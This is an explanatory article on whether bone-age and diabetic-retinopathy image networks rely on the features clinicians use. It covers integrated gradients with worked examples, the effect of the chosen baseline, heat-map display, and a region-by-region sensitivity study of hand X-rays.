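# Testing medical image models against clinician reasoning: heat maps on bone-age X-rays and concept tests on diabetic retinopathy

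## How clinicians and neural networks read hand X-rays and retinal photographs

Bone age is a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. A doctor estimates it from an X-ray of the hand and wrist and states it in months or years, which may be higher or lower than the child's actual age. Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Specialists grade it from a colour photograph, from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the proliferative stage, in which abnormal new vessels grow). Both tasks use a published standard to reduce an image to a single number, and neural networks now perform both at close to the level of trained human readers. That accuracy doesn't show whether the networks use the features that clinicians examine, so researchers have built two kinds of test to check.

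### Bone age

Doctors usually order a bone-age X-ray when a child is unusually short or tall, or when puberty comes early or late. The long bones of the hand and forearm lengthen near their ends, where a band of cartilage called the growth plate separates the shaft from a cap of bone, the epiphysis. Cartilage barely shows on an X-ray, so an active growth plate appears as a dark gap. As the child matures, the epiphysis widens until it matches the flared end of the shaft (the metaphysis), then begins to wrap over it, and finally fuses with it, closing the gap. The small carpal bones of the wrist start out as cartilage and become visible one at a time.

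The features that tell a reader most therefore change as the child grows, in a sequence that Cavallo, Mohn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Bone Age in Children*, set out:

| Stage | What the reader goes by |
|---|---|
| Infancy | The first two carpal bones, the capitate and hamate, which appear at about 2 months in girls and 4 months in boys |
| Early childhood | Five more carpal bones, which appear between about 2 and 6 years |
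| Before puberty | The width of the finger-bone epiphyses against the neighbouring metaphyses |
| Puberty | Epiphyses that begin to cap the metaphyses; the last carpal bone, the pisiform |
| Late puberty | Fusion in the fingertips, then the metacarpals (the bones of the palm), then the proximal and middle finger bones |
| After puberty | Fusion of the radius and ulna, the two forearm bones |

The most important regions of a hand X-ray depend on the child's age and sex. Concentrating on the carpal bones makes sense for a three-year-old but not for a fifteen-year-old, whose carpal bones have all appeared. Growth plates close roughly two years earlier in girls than in boys.

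Most doctors estimate bone age using the atlas that Greulich and Pyle published in 1950. It holds 31 standard X-rays for boys and 27 for girls, from a study of about 1,000 white and fairly well-off children in Cleveland, Ohio. The reader starts from the standard nearest the child's real age, compares the neighbouring ones and chooses the best match. Strictly, readers are supposed to check each bone separately, because the wrist and the fingers can differ in maturity by several years. A reading takes about 1.4 minutes, and Cavallo and colleagues report that 76% of paediatric endocrinologists and radiologists prefer this method.

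In the Tanner-Whitehouse method, the reader assesses bones of the hand and wrist individually. The second version (TW2) uses 20 bones: seven carpal bones, the radius and ulna, and eleven bones of the thumb, middle finger and little finger. The reader compares each bone with reference pictures and assigns it a stage from A to I. The reader then converts the stages into points, using a table with separate values for boys and girls, and converts the total into a bone age. This takes nearly eight minutes with TW2. The third version (TW3) drops the carpal bones and keeps the other 13.

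In *Bone age assessment*, Tewattanarat, Chaisiwamongkol and colleagues (2026) had 12 specialists in Thailand read 1,725 hand X-rays, with three specialists reading each image. Readings of the same image differed by 6.55 months on average with the atlas and by 6.58 months with TW3. Between a radiologist and an endocrinologist who both used the atlas, about 95% of differences should fall within 16 or 17 months either way. For one girl, the three atlas readings were 8 years 10 months, 10 years, and 11 years. The study also reports a reliability coefficient of 0.98 out of 1. The coefficient is high despite these differences because it compares them with the whole spread of ages, from infancy to 19, and half a year is small on that scale, though not to a doctor deciding about treatment.

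Cavallo and colleagues credit Tanner-Whitehouse with better reproducibility, but the Thai figures don't support this. Reading each bone separately may matter more than the choice of standard. *Reproducibility and inter-observer agreement of Greulich-Pyle protocol to estimate skeletal age* (2020) compared two observers on 100 adolescent footballers. Their whole-hand atlas readings differed moderately, but their averages over 30 separately read bones hardly differed. Observers can still disagree about a single bone. In *Skeletal age assessed by TW2 using 20-bone, carpal and RUS score systems* (2022), two observers gave the same stage to a given bone between 80% and 95% of the time.

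There is no independent true bone age to settle such differences. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (2022) defines the true bone age of an X-ray as the average rating of very many experts. It cites a study in which 12 readers' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.58 years (about 7 months).

### Diabetic retinopathy

A photograph of the retina shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, the branching blood vessels, and the macula, a darker area that serves detailed central vision. Retinopathy adds abnormalities to this picture. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, work with six signs, and Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, define each in plain terms:

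- **Microaneurysm:** a small red dot where the wall of a capillary bulges, usually the first visible sign.
- **Haemorrhage:** a bleed inside the retina, in the shape of a dot, blot or flame.
- **Hard exudate:** a yellow deposit of fat that has leaked from damaged vessels.
- **Soft exudate, or cotton wool spot:** a pale patch where the nerve-fibre layer has lost its blood supply.
- **Intraretinal microvascular abnormality (IRMA):** dilated or newly formed capillaries within the retina.
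- **New vessels:** abnormal vessels that grow on the optic disc or elsewhere on the retina.

The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale turns these signs into a grade. According to *The Central Role of Oxidative Stress in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), it condenses the 14 levels of an older research scale into five. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, give the criteria as follows:

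| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No abnormalities |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2, moderate | More than microaneurysms (haemorrhages, hard or soft exudates), but short of grade 3 |
| 3, severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, or beaded veins in at least two, or prominent IRMA in at least one; no signs of grade 4 |
| 4, proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye |

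Many screening programmes refer patients to a specialist from grade 2 upwards. The difference between grades 2 and 3 depends on the number and spread of haemorrhages, so a list of the signs present does not always determine the grade. Swelling at the macula has a separate scale, and a single colour photograph does not show it.

The written criteria also fail to cover some cases. Rovai and Rovai turned several published grading texts into logical rules and applied them literally. Under the 2017 version of the international scale, an eye whose only abnormality is a cotton wool spot receives no grade, because every non-proliferative grade above 0 requires microaneurysms. A human grader picks a sensible grade in such cases. Software must also return a result, which depends on the programmer's choices or the training labels.

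Graders also disagree about retinal photographs. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, attribute this to how subtle the features are. They describe the remedy most researchers consider best, which is for graders to discuss each case until they all agree. Few large datasets have been graded this way. Biswas and colleagues describe a set of 1,593 photographs, most of them from a large public collection, with labels revised by specialists; 640 of the images have a different grade from the public one. Behar, in *Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop* (2026), reports that a retinal specialist re-graded 3,984 public images without seeing the original labels and gave 65% of them a different grade. The team had picked images on which a model and the label disagreed, so the error rate across the whole collection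 is surely much lower.

### How a network gets from pixels to a number

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey X-ray and three for a colour photograph. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. Nadeem, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Bone Age Assessment Empowered with Deep Learning*, write the operation as

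y_j = f( Σ_i k_ij ⊗ x_i + b_j )

where the x_i are the incoming grids, k_ij is the filter that links grid i to output j, ⊗ is the sliding multiplication, b_j is a constant and f is a simple non-linear function. Each output y_j is a new grid, which the next layer takes as its input. Pooling layers shrink the grids in between, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

In *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment*, Lee, Tajmir and colleagues (2017) started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and found that its first filters mostly picked out edges, corners and blobs. Later layers combine such patterns into larger ones. The final layers use these to produce either an age or five numbers that serve as probabilities for the five retinopathy grades. Many bone-age networks also take the child's sex as an input.

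A training program sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts with random values or values copied from another trained network. Over thousands of images, it compares the network's output with a clinician's label and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

The tests use activations and gradients. *Activations* are the numbers that a layer produces for a particular image, and they form the network's internal description of it. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one value changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by one unit raises the predicted age by 0.02 months, the gradient for that pixel is about 0.02. The same calculation works for activations, and training uses it to adjust the weights.

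Image size limits what the network can use. Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *HierarchiRetina*, note that microaneurysms, the only sign of grade 1 (mild) retinopathy, span two or three pixels in a photograph shrunk to 512 by 512. They switched to 768 by 768 images and dropped training distortions that erased small dots. Their screening stage then caught 64.5% of mild cases, up from 52.8%.

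### Datasets and current accuracy

Most bone-age research uses the images that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a contest in 2017. The set has 12,611 images for training, 1,425 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 200 for the final test. *Bone age assessment based on deep neural networks* (2023) reports that the training images come from 6,833 boys and 5,778 girls, mostly aged 5 to 15. The label of each test image is a weighted average of six readings, according to *Deeplasia* (2023), whereas the images that entrants received for development had a single rating.

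*Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of labels in retinal datasets, grades for whole images and outlines around individual lesions. Grades are enough to train a network, but checking what it relies on usually requires outlines, which are much scarcer.

| Dataset | Images with a grade | Images with outlined signs |
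|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (Kaggle) | 35,126 in the training set | none |
| APTOS | 3,662 | none |
| Messidor-2 | 1,744 | none |
| FGADR | 1,842 | 1,842, all six signs |
| Retinal-Lesions | 1,593 | 1,593, eight types of lesion |
| IDRiD | 516 | 81, four signs |
| DDR | 4,105 in the test set | 757, four signs |

Advanced signs are rare even in datasets with expert outlines. FGADR has only 159 images with intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) and 49 with new vessels. None of these datasets includes outlines of beaded veins, one of the three findings that can each justify grade 3.

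*The automated Greulich and Pyle* (2024) reports that the best 2017 entry missed the reference age on the RSNA test images by about 4.27 months on average, and the median entry by 5.99. *A two-stream network with global-local feature fusion for bone age assessment* (Lou, Yang and Lu, 2026) reports an error of 3.81 months on the same images. On another collection, RHPE, its model's error was 4.88 months on the validation images and 5.65 on the test images. *A developmental stage-aware graph transformer framework for automated bone-age assessment* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.82 months on images held back from the RSNA training set. The test labels probably explain part of the difference, since an average of six readings contains less human noise than one reading. For the same reason, comparing 3.81 months with the 6.5 that separate two specialists favors the network, because the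 average it is tested against is steadier than any single reader.

For retinopathy, Behar's team trained their model on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, rotating which one was held out. The model gave the exact grade for 82% to 90% of images, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89 to 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The quadratic version weights each error by the square of its size, so a miss by two grades counts four times as much as a miss by one. Uddin and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.804 on 58,689 held-out images, using a stricter method that counted every case missed at the screening stage as an error.

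In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from routine screening in London. The systems detected 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases, compared with about 96% for first-line human graders. They detected 83.7% to 98.7% of all disease that needs referral, and raised false alarms on 4.3% to 61.4% of patients without visible retinopathy.

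### What accuracy leaves open

A network is trained on images and labels and is not told about growth plates or haemorrhages. It can reduce its error by using any feature that correlates with the label, including a shortcut such as a hospital tag that happens to be more common on the X-rays of older children. If the test images come from the same hospitals, the shortcut works on them too, and the score stays high. Lou and colleagues saw a hint of this in their model, which responded somewhat to lead markers and film edges.

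A network's design also doesn't determine what information it uses. Uddin and colleagues gave their grading network outlines of the lesions along with the photograph, to help guide the grade. When they removed the outlines, kappa changed by no more than 0.0003. The network may still have used lesions it detected in the photograph itself, but it wasn't using the outlines meant to guarantee that it did.

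The two tests measure a network's agreement with clinicians. The first checks whether the areas that most influence the network's output are the ones clinicians look at. A network processes every pixel, so researchers score how much each one influences the output, display the scores as a heat map, and compare the bright areas with growth plates or with lesions that experts have outlined. The second checks whether the output depends on the signs clinicians name. Researchers collect images with and without a sign, such as haemorrhages, find how the network's activations differ between the two groups, and use gradients to check whether a small shift towards "haemorrhage" would raise the score for a given grade.

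Checking whether a network uses the right region of an image is different from checking whether it uses the right clinical sign, and a network can pass one check and fail the other. Storås and Sundgaard point out that a heat map does not explain why an area lit up. The same bright patch could appear over a growth plate whether the network had learned the width of the gap or the apparent density of the surrounding bone. Conversely, even if a network's grades depend on haemorrhages in general, it may have responded to a dark smudge on the lens rather than the haemorrhage in a particular patient's photograph.

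## Integrated gradients: what a pixel's score means

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), the method behind many of the heat maps that researchers compare with bones and retinal lesions. IG gives each pixel a positive or negative score in the units of the network's output, which are months for a bone-age network. A score of +3 means that IG attributes to that pixel 3 months of the difference between the ages predicted for the X-ray and for a reference image, called the baseline. The baseline represents the absence of information and is often all black. The choice of baseline greatly affects the map, and there is no fixed rule for making it.

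### From one gradient to many

The simplest heat map shows each pixel's gradient at the image itself. This fails when the output has levelled off. If a network already gives severe retinopathy a probability near 1, a small change in any pixel may barely affect the output, even if that pixel helped raise it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network whose output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input's score is zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

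Integrated gradients collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the image:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, x_i is the brightness of pixel i in the image, x'_i is its brightness in the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

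A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline.
2. Make a series of blends between the baseline and the image. With a black baseline, these are copies of the image that start dim and grow brighter.
3. Calculate the gradient for every pixel in every blend.
4. Average each pixel's gradients and multiply by the difference between its brightness in the image and in the baseline.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with the difference between the two outputs. If they don't roughly match, use more blends.

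Between 20 and 300 blends usually bring the total within 5%.

Two other methods appear often in medical studies. Grad-CAM, as *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it, uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, so its maps are coarser. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

### A worked example

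Take an invented network that reads an X-ray of only three pixels, a, b and c, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It predicts bone age in months as

F = 100 + 40a + 20ab + 60c

For an image with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the prediction is 150 months. For an all-black image it is 100, so the scores have to account for 50 months. The gradient is 40 + 20b for pixel a, 20a for pixel b, and always 60 for pixel c. With five blends the calculation runs as follows:

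| Position on the path (α) | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Gradient for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 8 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 16 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Average | 46 | 12 | 60 |
| Difference from black | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score** | **46** | **6** | **0** |

The scores add up to 52 instead of 50 because five blends are too few to approximate the integral accurately. With fifty blends, the total is 50.2. The exact integral gives scores of 45, 5 and 0, which add up to 50.

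The plain gradients at the image are 50, 20 and 60, which makes c the most important pixel by that measure, but its IG score is zero. The results differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to a pixel's current value, while IG divides the total change in output between the baseline and the image among the pixels.

The term 20ab contributes 10 months that neither pixel produces alone. Integrated gradients splits those months equally between a and b because both pixels brighten in step along the path. If a had brightened fully before b, the scores would have been 40 for a and 10 for b, and if b had gone first, they would have been 50 and 0.

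### The axioms, and why the authors wanted them

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method by listing properties that any attribution method should have. Three matter most here:

- **Sensitivity:** if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel only, and the outputs differ, that pixel gets a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible image get the same scores, however different they are inside.
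- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

The plain gradient lacks sensitivity, as the levelled-off example shows. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use their own rules to pass the output back through the network layer by layer, break implementation invariance. The paper also proves that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

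"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" relies on axioms because its authors couldn't find an experiment that reliably distinguishes good attribution methods from bad ones. They considered altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They also considered measuring how much of the score lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings can be informative too. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the map also marked the leaf. A poor result on such a test may be due to the network, the attribution method or the altered image.

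The same difficulty affects any comparison of heat maps with growth plates or lesions. A bright area outside the growth plates could mean that the network uses something else, or that the method put the score in the wrong place. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They took ordinary IG maps of medical images and erased every score outside the regions that experts had outlined. If the classifiers relied on those regions, removing the pixels that still had high scores should have made the output fall quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. The researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were using information outside the outlines or reacting to the altered images, so they stopped treating the test as a measure of medically meaningful attribution.

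The sensitivity axiom applies only when a single pixel differs from the baseline, but in a real image almost all of them do. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) constructed two-pixel functions whose output drops sharply if either pixel changes. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, because the function's behaviour elsewhere on the path affected the result. They found sums over larger regions more reliable, which is some reason to trust the total for a whole bone more than the score of any one pixel in it.

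### The baseline problem

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't help anyone choose between them. With a white baseline, the three-pixel network's starting output is 220 months and the scores have to account for a difference of −70:

| Pixel | Brightness | Score, black baseline | Score, white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 45 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 5 | −10 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Sum | | 50 | −70 |

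Both columns use the same network and image, and both sets of scores are correct. Pixel c scores zero against the black baseline because it is black itself, so the formula multiplies its gradient by a difference of zero, even though turning the pixel white would add 60 months to the predicted age. Pixel a has almost all the credit against the black baseline but scores zero against the white one because it is white.

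Kapishnikov and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, the heat map highlights the bright background and leaves the middle of the beetle blank. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical analogy, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets no score, even though it is the reason the model predicts danger.

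Most of a hand X-ray's background is black. With a black baseline, every pure black pixel automatically scores zero, though bright objects in the background, such as lead markers, can still show up. A map that highlights only the hand is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores the background. If a network judged age partly by how much empty space surrounds a small hand, the map would still leave that space blank. Plain gradients can be nonzero at black pixels, and the next section describes a bone-age study that measured them outside the hand.

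The black baseline also lowers the scores of the feature radiologists care about most, the dark gap of an active growth plate. The gap is seldom pure black, so its scores don't always fall to zero. A heat map that marks the bone ends and leaves the gap dim may therefore come from a network that measures the gap quite precisely.

For dark lesions on the retina, the baseline can even reverse the sign. Suppose a network detects a haemorrhage by subtracting the brightness of a spot from the brightness of the retina around it. The retina is at 0.6 and the spot at 0.2, so the output is 0.4. Four baselines give these scores:

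| Baseline | Surrounding retina | Spot | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (both 0) | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| White (both 1) | −0.4 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Heavily blurred image (both about 0.55) | +0.05 | +0.35 | 0.4 |
| The same eye without the haemorrhage (both 0.6) | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

With the black baseline, the haemorrhage counts as evidence against disease because its slight brightness reduces the output. Its darkness, which is what the network detects, adds nothing to its score. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the output for the baseline is close to zero, which is true of all four baselines.

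This affects how to read the retinopathy example in the 2017 paper, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks". The paper shows the scores for one photograph, computed with a black baseline on a network that grades retinopathy. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside. The paper concludes that the network focuses on the boundary. But if the lesions were dark, a network that compares the whole spot with its surroundings would produce the same pattern. The example is good evidence that lesions influenced this grade, but much weaker evidence about which property of the lesions did so.

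### Ways around a single colour

Kapishnikov and colleagues average the maps from a black and a white baseline. A pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, so every pixel differs from at least one baseline and can receive a nonzero score. In the three-pixel example, the averages for a, b and c are 22.5, −2.5 and −30. Pixel c's score is no longer zero, but b's scores from the two baselines largely cancel.

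Another remedy, expected gradients, averages over baselines that are real images from the dataset. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that no pixel value is then unimportant by definition. A black image also has no natural bone age, so the 100 months in the worked example are arbitrary. If the baselines are instead other children's X-rays, the scores add up to the difference between this child's predicted age and the average prediction for the others, which a doctor can at least interpret.

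Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, drop the baseline as a separate choice. Their method, blur integrated gradients, starts from a very blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it:

BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ from α = ∞ to 0 of (∂F/∂L) × (∂L/∂α) dα

L is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y) when the blur has strength α. The first factor is the usual gradient, and the second is how fast the pixel's brightness changes with the blur. A haemorrhage blends into the surrounding retina when the image is blurred and darkens as the image sharpens, so it gets credit for being darker than its surroundings. Blurring also has a mathematical advantage over starting from random noise, because it only removes structure, whereas a blend of noise and image can contain spots that are in neither the lesion nor the healthy tissue.

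Xu and colleagues compared the methods on two retinal photographs. In one, with moderate retinopathy, integrated gradients with a noise baseline marked the hard exudates but also a bright camera artifact on the optic disc. The blur version marked the lesions but not the artifact. In the other, with proliferative disease, both versions marked the new vessels on the disc. Grad-CAM gave that area only negative scores, and the noise baseline added many stray dots elsewhere.

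The authors count the bright spot as an error of the older method, but it is an error only if the network ignored the spot, and they report no test of that. They did run such a test for a photograph of an eggnog carton, where only the blur version marked the label. The network classified similar containers without that label as water jugs, so the label did matter. On 141 retinal photographs with outlined lesions, the blur version did slightly better than the black baseline on one measure of overlap (0.831 against 0.828) and worse on another (0.293 against 0.307).

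With a blurred baseline, the user no longer picks a colour but still has to decide how much blur removes all the information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that this baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. It therefore suits microaneurysms better than the interior of a large, even bleed.

### Baselines for medical images since 2025

Researchers still use very different baselines. *Explainable AI-driven diagnosis model for early glaucoma detection* uses a black image for retinal photographs. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) uses the average colour of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) works with measurements of the retinal vessels, and its baseline varies across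 the retina because normal vessel density does. For brain scans, *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* uses the average scan of people without cognitive impairment. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour predictions on tissue slides, using samples from slides without tumours as the baseline.

Maps from different studies are hard to compare when the studies use different baselines or numbers of steps. On 500 everyday photographs, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that the benchmark score of integrated gradients rose from 0.16 with a black baseline to 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that authors report their baseline and number of steps.

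Geiger and colleagues provide the most direct medical comparison of baselines. They argue that a medical baseline should show a plausible healthy state, and they use generative models to produce a healthy version of each patient's own image. They tested this on recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and brain scans with tumours. Among the plain-colour baselines, the better choice depended on how the disease looks. A collapsed lung can appear as a dark area, and there the standard black baseline did worse than white, as the formula predicts, with an overlap score of 0.12 against 0.15 (1 would be perfect). The tumours were mostly bright, and there black did better than white, with 0.39 against 0.21.

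The generated baselines did best or nearly best throughout. This is the share of each map's total score that fell outside the experts' outlines:

| Images | Black baseline | Best generated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal pressure | 85% | 72% |
| Chest X-ray | 92% | 85% |
| Brain scan | 65% | 60% |

Even with this improvement, most of the score falls outside the outlines in the best case. The method also needs a generative model that produces convincing healthy images, and according to the paper, the model it used often failed to do this on chest X-rays.

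Using a healthy twin as the baseline also partly determines the scores in advance. Geiger and colleagues prove that with a perfect twin, only the diseased pixels can have non-zero scores, because pixels that are the same in both images have a difference of zero. Pixel c scored zero for the same reason. If a network relies on a hospital tag and the healthy twin keeps the tag, the tag scores zero and the map looks medically sensible. The proof excludes this case by requiring the network's output for the twin to be neutral, so anyone who uses such a baseline should check that output before trusting the map. The check is less useful with one of the two generators, because it keeps editing the image until the classifier is 99% confident that the image is normal. The other generator works without the classifier.

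Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a different rule. The baseline should lie on the classifier's decision boundary, where two classes are equally likely, and should resemble the training data and be as close as possible to the image under study. They care about the sign of the scores because a doctor may want to know whether more or less of something indicates disease. In their examples, such a baseline gave only positive scores, while a distant one gave both positive and negative scores. They tested the rule only on synthetic data with two classes. The rule doesn't carry over directly to bone age, where the output is a number and there is no boundary between classes.

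### What reaches the doctor's screen

Doctors see the scores as a picture, which requires further choices about how to turn numbers into colours. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that a few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest. If brightness is proportional to score, only about 500 pixels in a million-pixel image are visible, whereas showing 80% of the total score would take about 150,000. One remedy is clipping, which displays all scores above a threshold at full brightness so that weaker scores become visible.

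In one example, the network correctly graded a case of severe retinopathy. The proportional map did not show many of the microaneurysms and haemorrhages, and only faintly marked the abnormal capillaries (IRMA) that were important to the diagnosis. A clipped map of the same scores showed these abnormalities. A doctor with only the proportional map might have concluded that the network had failed to detect much of the disease.

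The team then asked five ophthalmologists which display better supported their own grading, with two of them judging each image. On 87 images, they preferred the proportional map to the clipped one by about two to one. The proportional maps marked irrelevant features less often but missed important ones more often. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines around the main areas to the clipped map, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often. The study did not measure whether any display made the doctors more accurate. The team warns that tuning displays until they match what doctors expect would encourage confirmation bias.

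One of the clipped maps marked the notch at the edge of the photograph, a feature of the camera unrelated to retinopathy. The authors suggest that some cameras may have supplied more of certain kinds of case, so that the model learned to use the notch as a shortcut. Some current displays would hide a response like this. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* keeps only the positive scores, averages them over squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blanks out everything beyond the visible retina. Discarding the negative scores would remove the interiors of the lesions in the 2017 example, and blanking out the area beyond the retina would remove any response to a mark there.

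## Bone-age models: do the maps fall on the bones radiologists examine?

The maps mostly fall on the bones radiologists examine, though the evidence is weaker than the published images make it look. Most maps of hand X-rays highlight the wrist and the joints more than the shafts of the bones, and several change with the child's age roughly as an atlas would predict. But many studies show only a few selected images, and the most detailed measurements found the highest sensitivity in places with no bone. These studies used plain gradients, occlusion, or Grad-CAM and related methods. A later section describes an experiment that ran integrated gradients on hand X-rays with planted hospital tags.

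### Sensitivity region by region

The most detailed measurements come from Wang (2021), in *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination*. Wang trained a network on 6,021 X-rays of boys from the RSNA collection and tested it on 100 others, with bone ages from 15 months to 18 years. Its average error was 0.68 years, or about 8 months. That is within the range of human readers, but nearly twice the error of the best 2017 contest entry on the contest's test images.

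Wang computed plain gradients by changing one pixel at a time. The program predicted the bone age, made one pixel brighter by one unit on a scale from 0 to 254, predicted again and recorded the difference. Repeating this for every pixel in the hand took about 13 minutes per X-ray. The differences are tiny. A sensitivity of 0.006 months per unit means that brightening the pixel by one unit changed the predicted age by four or five hours.

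Wang then outlined five regions on each hand and averaged the absolute values of the gradients in each. The shares in the table cover only the five regions inside the hand, and the last column estimates each region's total sensitivity by multiplying its mean sensitivity by its area.

| Region | Share of area | Mean sensitivity (months per unit) | Share of total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 25.5% | 0.0061 | 30.3% |
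| Middle of the metacarpals | 12.3% | 0.0039 | 9.3% |
| Knuckles | 22.5% | 0.0054 | 23.7% |
| Fingers | 36.1% | 0.0043 | 30.3% |
| Muscle beside the thumb | 3.5% | 0.0092 | 6.3% |
| Outside the hand (5 images only) | | 0.0340 | |

Two results match the atlases. The middle of the metacarpals, which matures early and changes little afterwards, had the lowest sensitivity. The wrist had the highest sensitivity of the four bony regions, and its relative sensitivity was greatest in the youngest boys and fell with age. Wang concluded that the network uses the whole hand and that the areas it uses at each age are similar to those humans use.

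The wrist, knuckles and fingers, which radiologists examine, make up about 84% of the hand's area and hold about 84% of the sensitivity, as they would if the network were equally sensitive everywhere. It therefore means little that most of a map falls on clinically relevant parts, since they cover most of the hand. The age trend is better evidence because evenly spread sensitivity would not produce it.

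Inside the hand, sensitivity was highest in the muscle between the thumb and the index finger, which Wang says holds no information about bone age. Sensitivity there was roughly 1.6 to 2 times the average of the four bony regions at every age. Wang also checked the black area outside the hand in five images and found sensitivity more than five times that of the wrist.

### Why the muscle and the background score so high

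Before training, Wang set everything outside the hand to black. According to Wang, the network therefore never learned how to handle changes in those pixels and responds to them unpredictably. Wang suggests that the network is similarly vulnerable in the muscle, where noise or an unexpected structure could cause an error.

This explanation partly works for the background. Training did not penalize the network for reacting to a stray dot in the black area, so a strong reaction is not very surprising. But the network uses the same filters for the background and the bones, whereas Wang writes as if the background pixels had their own weights, which training failed to reduce to zero. The training program also shifted the images by up to 15% and rotated them by up to 40 degrees, so a position outside the hand in one image was often inside the hand in another.

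The explanation fails for the muscle. The mask blacked out only the area outside the hand, so the muscle varied between training images like any other tissue, and the network could have learned from thousands of images that the muscle doesn't matter.

The model may have been unable to learn to ignore muscle. Wang's description suggests that only the last few layers were trained on X-rays, while the convolutional layers kept the filters they had learned from everyday photographs. The last layers received 2,048 numbers, each pooled over the whole image. Pooling left little information about where a pattern was, so these layers could hardly respond to it in a bone while ignoring it in muscle.

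It's also possible that the muscle contains information. Boys' hands become thicker and more muscular during puberty, which changes how much of the X-ray beam passes through them. A network could detect this change even though no atlas mentions it.

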